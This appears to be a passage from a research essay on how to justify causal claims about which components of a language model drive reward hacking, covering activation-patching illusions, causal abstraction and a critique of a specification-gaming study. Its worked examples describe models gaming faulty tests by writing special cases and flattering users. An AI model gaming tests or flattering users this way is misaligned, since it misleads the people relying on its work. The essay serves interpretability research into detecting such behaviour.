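### The intervention changed only the intended thing

Some unintended changes are easy to imagine, such as general damage to the model or a push towards ending its turn. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a less obvious one that affects patches replacing only an activation's component along a single direction.

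They explain it with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. The network has three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 hold the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is:

output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 has no connection to the output. The table shows the effect of patching activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Patch | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
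|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal direction works as well as patching unit 3, although units 1 and 2 play no part in the network's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues call unit 1 causally disconnected, because it differs between the two runs but can't affect the output, and unit 2 dormant, because it can affect the output but is always the same in both runs. Patching along a direction that mixes the two units carries the difference in unit 1 over to unit 2 and sets it to 2, a value it never takes on its own. They call the patch's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

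They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the name-completion task. They used optimisation to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that makes the model behave as if the two names were swapped, and a second direction in the residual stream after that layer. They also removed the ineffective part of each direction, which for the MLP is the part that doesn't affect what it writes to the residual stream.

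| Site of the patch | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Direction in the MLP, trimmed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream, trimmed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, yet patching one direction inside it removed almost half of that answer's lead. MLPs are especially prone to this problem. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. A search for a hacking direction could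 therefore find one in an MLP that plays no part in hacking.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so even a good direction will usually include a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the trimming test to unit 3 of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After trimming, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains and the test seems to reject the right answer.

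That figure depends on whether the trimmed direction is rescaled. Trimming shortens the direction, which weakens the patch. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as the definition of such a patch requires, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would widen the gap, but in this network rescaling closes it. The misleading diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and both directions trim down to the same one. The network therefore can't settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's division into good and misleading directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles.

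Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they would read as a failure to find anything. In their own work on a different model, directions found by the same method often gave the predicted answer about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components often share a signal and three such effects together would change the answer.

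*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) again compares a patch along one direction with a patch of the whole component. The whole-component patch inserts activations from a real run, so it leaves dormant parts at their usual values. If it has almost no effect, the network probably doesn't produce the one-direction effect by itself. The paper also shows that a larger effect from the one-direction patch doesn't prove an illusion, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also has a larger effect than the whole-stream patch. Checking the patch's size wouldn't catch the problem either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

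Most hacking directions found so far lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. The risk is greatest for directions found by optimisation. A researcher who reports such a direction should build matched prompts and report the effect of patching the whole component as well as the effect of patching the direction.

### The measured outcome was hacking

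An intervention can lower the hack rate by turning hacks into ordinary failures, or raise a judge's score by changing only the tone of an answer. Researchers can largely avoid these problems by using tasks that supply both the proxy and the true reward, provided they report every outcome and not just the hack rate.

The objection is harder to answer when the researcher measures an intermediate step, such as the activation of a later head or the output of a probe, and may then reason that component A changes step B and B changes hacking, so A must change hacking. Mueller shows why this reasoning fails with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

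A similar circuit could exist in a coding model. Suppose head A carries a signal that the tests must pass, which adds 3 to the hack's lead. Head B responds to this signal by subtracting 3, and the rest of the model contributes −1. The lead is −1, so the model answers honestly. Removing B raises the lead to 2 and the model hacks, so the honest answer depends on B, and B's output depends on A. But removing A leaves the lead at −1, because B then subtracts nothing.

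Mueller gives conditions under which, if A affects B and B affects the outcome, A also affects the outcome. One set requires that every route from A to the outcome passes through B, and that A can bring B to any of its possible values. The whole residual stream at a layer can act as such a bottleneck, but single heads and neurons rarely will. The researcher therefore has to measure the effect on hacking itself.

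Measuring only the final outcome can miss components that explain how a signal arises. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a small model that continues numbered lists. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included a feature for "the next item" in layer 3, with nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit included earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. A study of hacking might miss the components that detect a faulty test for the same reason.

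### No other site would do as well

Testing one component at a time can miss equally good causes. Mueller takes another example from Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the breaking depends on neither throw alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, the case is preemption. The backup heads that take part in self-repair work like Billy's rock in this second case.

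A continuous measure such as the logit difference doesn't always reveal overdetermination. Suppose either of two neurons alone can bring a later component to 95% of its maximum activation, and both together bring it to 99%. Removing one neuron lowers the activation by only 4 percentage points, so a researcher who keeps only large effects would discard both neurons.

Mueller recommends both ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is inactive. The component counts as a cause if either edit changes the behaviour as expected. Injecting the signal from either neuron would then reveal that neuron's effect.

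It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each one can still be detected. But if models store some behaviours more redundantly than others, searches for single components will miss those behaviours more often.

A search that missed nothing could still end with several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They approached it in two ways:

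- They looked for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, then asked what each neuron in the circuit represents. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations.
- They started from an algorithm, then looked for neurons that respond to interventions as its variables should. More than one algorithm matched perfectly, and the same algorithm matched in several places.

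XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives a researcher few chances to tell explanations apart. A language model receives far more varied inputs but also has far more components, so telling explanations apart could be easier or harder than it is for XOR.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. A developer who only wants less hacking can use any site that works, even if others would work equally well. Someone who claims to know how the model hacks also needs evidence against incompatible explanations, because those imply different results for untried interventions. Wang and Veitch found that optimised edits to random heads often worked as well as those to the heads researchers had chosen for truthfulness. A defensible version of the causal claim is that editing the component works better than making the same kind of edit at random sites and at the best alternatives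 the researcher tested.

### The result holds on other hacks

Different kinds of hack may not share a mechanism. For example, the steering direction that Meek and colleagues built from coding tasks transferred only partly to writing tasks.

The researcher can reply by narrowing the claim. "This head is necessary for special-casing in this model, on tasks with contradictory tests" may be true even if the head has no effect on sycophancy. To support a broader claim, the researcher could choose the component using special-casing alone, then test it on attempts where editing the tests is the only available hack. Mueller similarly recommends evaluating on data that differ in controlled ways from the data used to find the component.

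A claim can also be too narrow. If the same edit changes lying in fiction as much as it changes hacking, the component probably has a more general role, and calling it a hacking component would be misleading. Tests on related behaviours that aren't hacks are therefore as important as tests on other hacks.

### What a justified claim looks like

The theory of causal abstraction describes what a researcher would have to show to meet most of these objections together. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. They treat both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules that determine each variable from others. The researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network and specifies how activations there translate into the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network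 if matching interventions on the two always lead to matching results.

The main test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it has on another input. In the network, this is activation patching. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network and compares the outputs:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the network gives the output the algorithm predicts / all swaps

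Geiger and colleagues show that patching, ablation and steering all fit this framework. Mediation corresponds to a simple algorithm, a chain from the input through one variable to the output.

In an invented example of reward hacking, the task is to write a function that doubles a number, and a faulty test expects 9 for the input 4. The proposed algorithm has two variables, the value the test expects and whether passing the tests takes priority. If passing takes priority, the model writes a special case that returns the expected value. Otherwise it writes a function that doubles its input. The researcher assigns each variable to a direction in the network and swaps one at a time.

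| Run to edit | Variable replaced | Source of the new value | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test expects 9, lenient instructions | expected value | test expects 11, lenient | special case returning 11 |
| Test expects 9, lenient instructions | priority | test expects 9, strict | honest function |
| Test expects 9, strict instructions | priority | test expects 11, lenient | special case returning 9 |
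| Test expects 9, strict instructions | expected value | test expects 11, lenient | honest function |

These predictions are much harder to meet than a fall in the hack rate. If swapping the priority in a strict run produced a special case that returned 11, the priority direction would also carry the expected value. If swapping the expected value in a strict run produced any hack, the expected-value direction would carry more than a number. An intervention that caused a general loss of coding ability would also fail the test, because two of the four swaps should produce a working hack.

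The accuracy needs a baseline. If the algorithm predicts an honest answer for 80% of the swaps, a model that never hacks scores 80% without having either variable. Balancing the predicted outcomes, or reporting accuracy separately for each, avoids this problem.

The accuracy also means little unless the researcher limits how activations may translate into variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs lead to different activations, and that every possible output has some activation that produces it. A powerful enough translation can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that makes the network output that answer.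 The network can therefore match the algorithm without implementing it, because the translation does the computation.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments where, with non-linear translations, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name-completion task, even though such models can't complete any sentence sensibly. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the complexity of the translation is informative.

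Restricting the translation to linear functions, in effect to directions, avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. In practice, a researcher can fix the type of translation in advance and also apply it to an untrained network. If the untrained network scores nearly as high, the result is weak evidence about the trained one.

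### The layer-6 study of specification gaming

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* makes strong causal claims about layer 6 of a Qwen-3 model, so it is a useful test of the argument. The researchers trained three variants of the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The aligned variant learned from real human preferences. The length-gaming variant learned from pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer, and the sycophancy variant from pairs in which it contained added flattery.

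The study measured behaviour on 450 prompts from three general benchmarks, and in a smaller separate test.

| | Aligned | Length-gaming | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score, benchmarks | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.407 |
| Length in characters, benchmarks | 3,440 | 3,480 | 3,399 |
| Sycophancy score, smaller test | 0.452 | 0.498 | 0.632 |
| Length in characters, smaller test | 1,243 | 1,270 | 1,041 |

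The variants behaved alike on the benchmarks. The study interprets this as a sign that the models had taken on a gaming objective that behavioural tests can't detect. A simpler explanation is that the training barely changed their behaviour on such prompts. Even the length-gaming variant wrote answers only about 1% longer than the aligned one.

The smaller test gives some evidence that the flattery training worked. The sycophancy and aligned variants differ by 0.18, and the study lists eight hand-written sycophancy prompts. If the scores come from one answer to each prompt, that gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, because individual scores have standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.28.

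Linear probes identified the three variants almost perfectly from the output of the layer 6 MLP. Like the classifiers Wilhelm and colleagues trained, the probes could have relied on differences between the variants unrelated to flattery. The study's own measurements support this reading. A regression from the activations to the sycophancy score explained none of the variation at any layer, and an activation's projection onto the sycophancy direction barely correlated with the score.

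One of the causal tests did not run the rest of the model. The researchers added the sycophancy direction to stored activations and passed the results to the probe, which classified all of them as sycophantic. This shows that a large enough push crosses the probe's boundary, but not what the model would write. The push was half a standard deviation. The study gives the standard deviation along this direction as about 197.5, and the distance between the average aligned and sycophantic activations as about 4.24. If those figures apply here, the push was about 23 times that distance.

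In a behavioural test, the researchers edited layer 6 while the models wrote their answers. The table shows the results for the aligned variant, with injection strengths given as multiples of the natural difference.

| Intervention | Sycophancy score | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | coherent |
| Add the sycophancy direction, 25 times | 0.455 | coherent |
| Add the sycophancy direction, 50 times | 0.417 | repetition loops |
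| Remove the sycophancy direction | 0.631 | strings of punctuation |
| Remove the length direction | 0.423 | coherent |

The increase of 0.033 is statistically significant and is modest evidence of influence, but it is the best result from a sweep of strengths. The study reports random controls for removing directions but not for adding them. The score is also a poor measure of sycophancy. It combines a classifier, similarity to example answers, and a count of flattering phrases and exclamation marks. Strings of punctuation scored far higher than any coherent answer in this experiment, which the study describes as an artefact.

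Whether the direction is necessary for sycophancy remains untested, because removing it made the text incoherent. The direction accounted for 87% of the variance in layer 6, far more than a difference of 4.24 between variants could explain, so it probably captures something required for ordinary language. The study also reports no edit that reduced sycophancy and left the text coherent, although its abstract says that steering and ablation suppress misaligned behaviour.

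The results also don't establish that layer 6 is special, because the researchers steered only there. The evidence is mixed on whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, since the sycophancy and length directions were almost at right angles in layer 6 (85°) but only 17° apart in the last layer. The study supports the claims that the variant can be identified from layer 6 activations and that steering very strongly along one direction slightly raises a sycophancy score.

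### Which evidence supports which wording

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims that other researchers can falsify and reproduce. Claims are easier to falsify and reproduce when their wording matches the evidence, because each wording predicts the result of a specific experiment. The claims in the list below generally become stronger, although necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. Each claim applies only to the model and the kinds of hack that the researcher tested.

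1. "Contains information about hacking": a probe predicts hacking from the component's activations on new tasks, within a single model. This requires no intervention.
2. "Can influence hacking": editing the component changes the hack rate more than random edits of the same size at the same site. The model can still solve the original tasks, and the researcher reports what replaces the hacks.
3. "Is necessary for this hack": removing the component's contribution, or replacing it with the activation from an honest run, stops the hack and leads to honest submissions. Other edits that cause similar damage to coding ability do not.
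4. "Is sufficient for this hack": copying the component's activation from a hacking run into an honest run produces a working hack, and copying activations from unrelated runs does not.
5. "Mediates part of the effect of the instructions": swapping whole activations between matched prompts, in both directions, moves the hack rate by a stated share of the difference between the prompts. If the claim is about a direction, patching the whole component has an effect too.
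6. "Is part of a mechanism for this hack": an algorithm that includes the component correctly predicts which swaps change the output, what the new output is, and which swaps change nothing. The researcher fixed the type of translation in advance, and an untrained network scores much lower.
7. "Is the mechanism": the algorithm also predicts the results for kinds of hack that played no part in finding it. Searches over groups of components and rival algorithms have found nothing that does as well.
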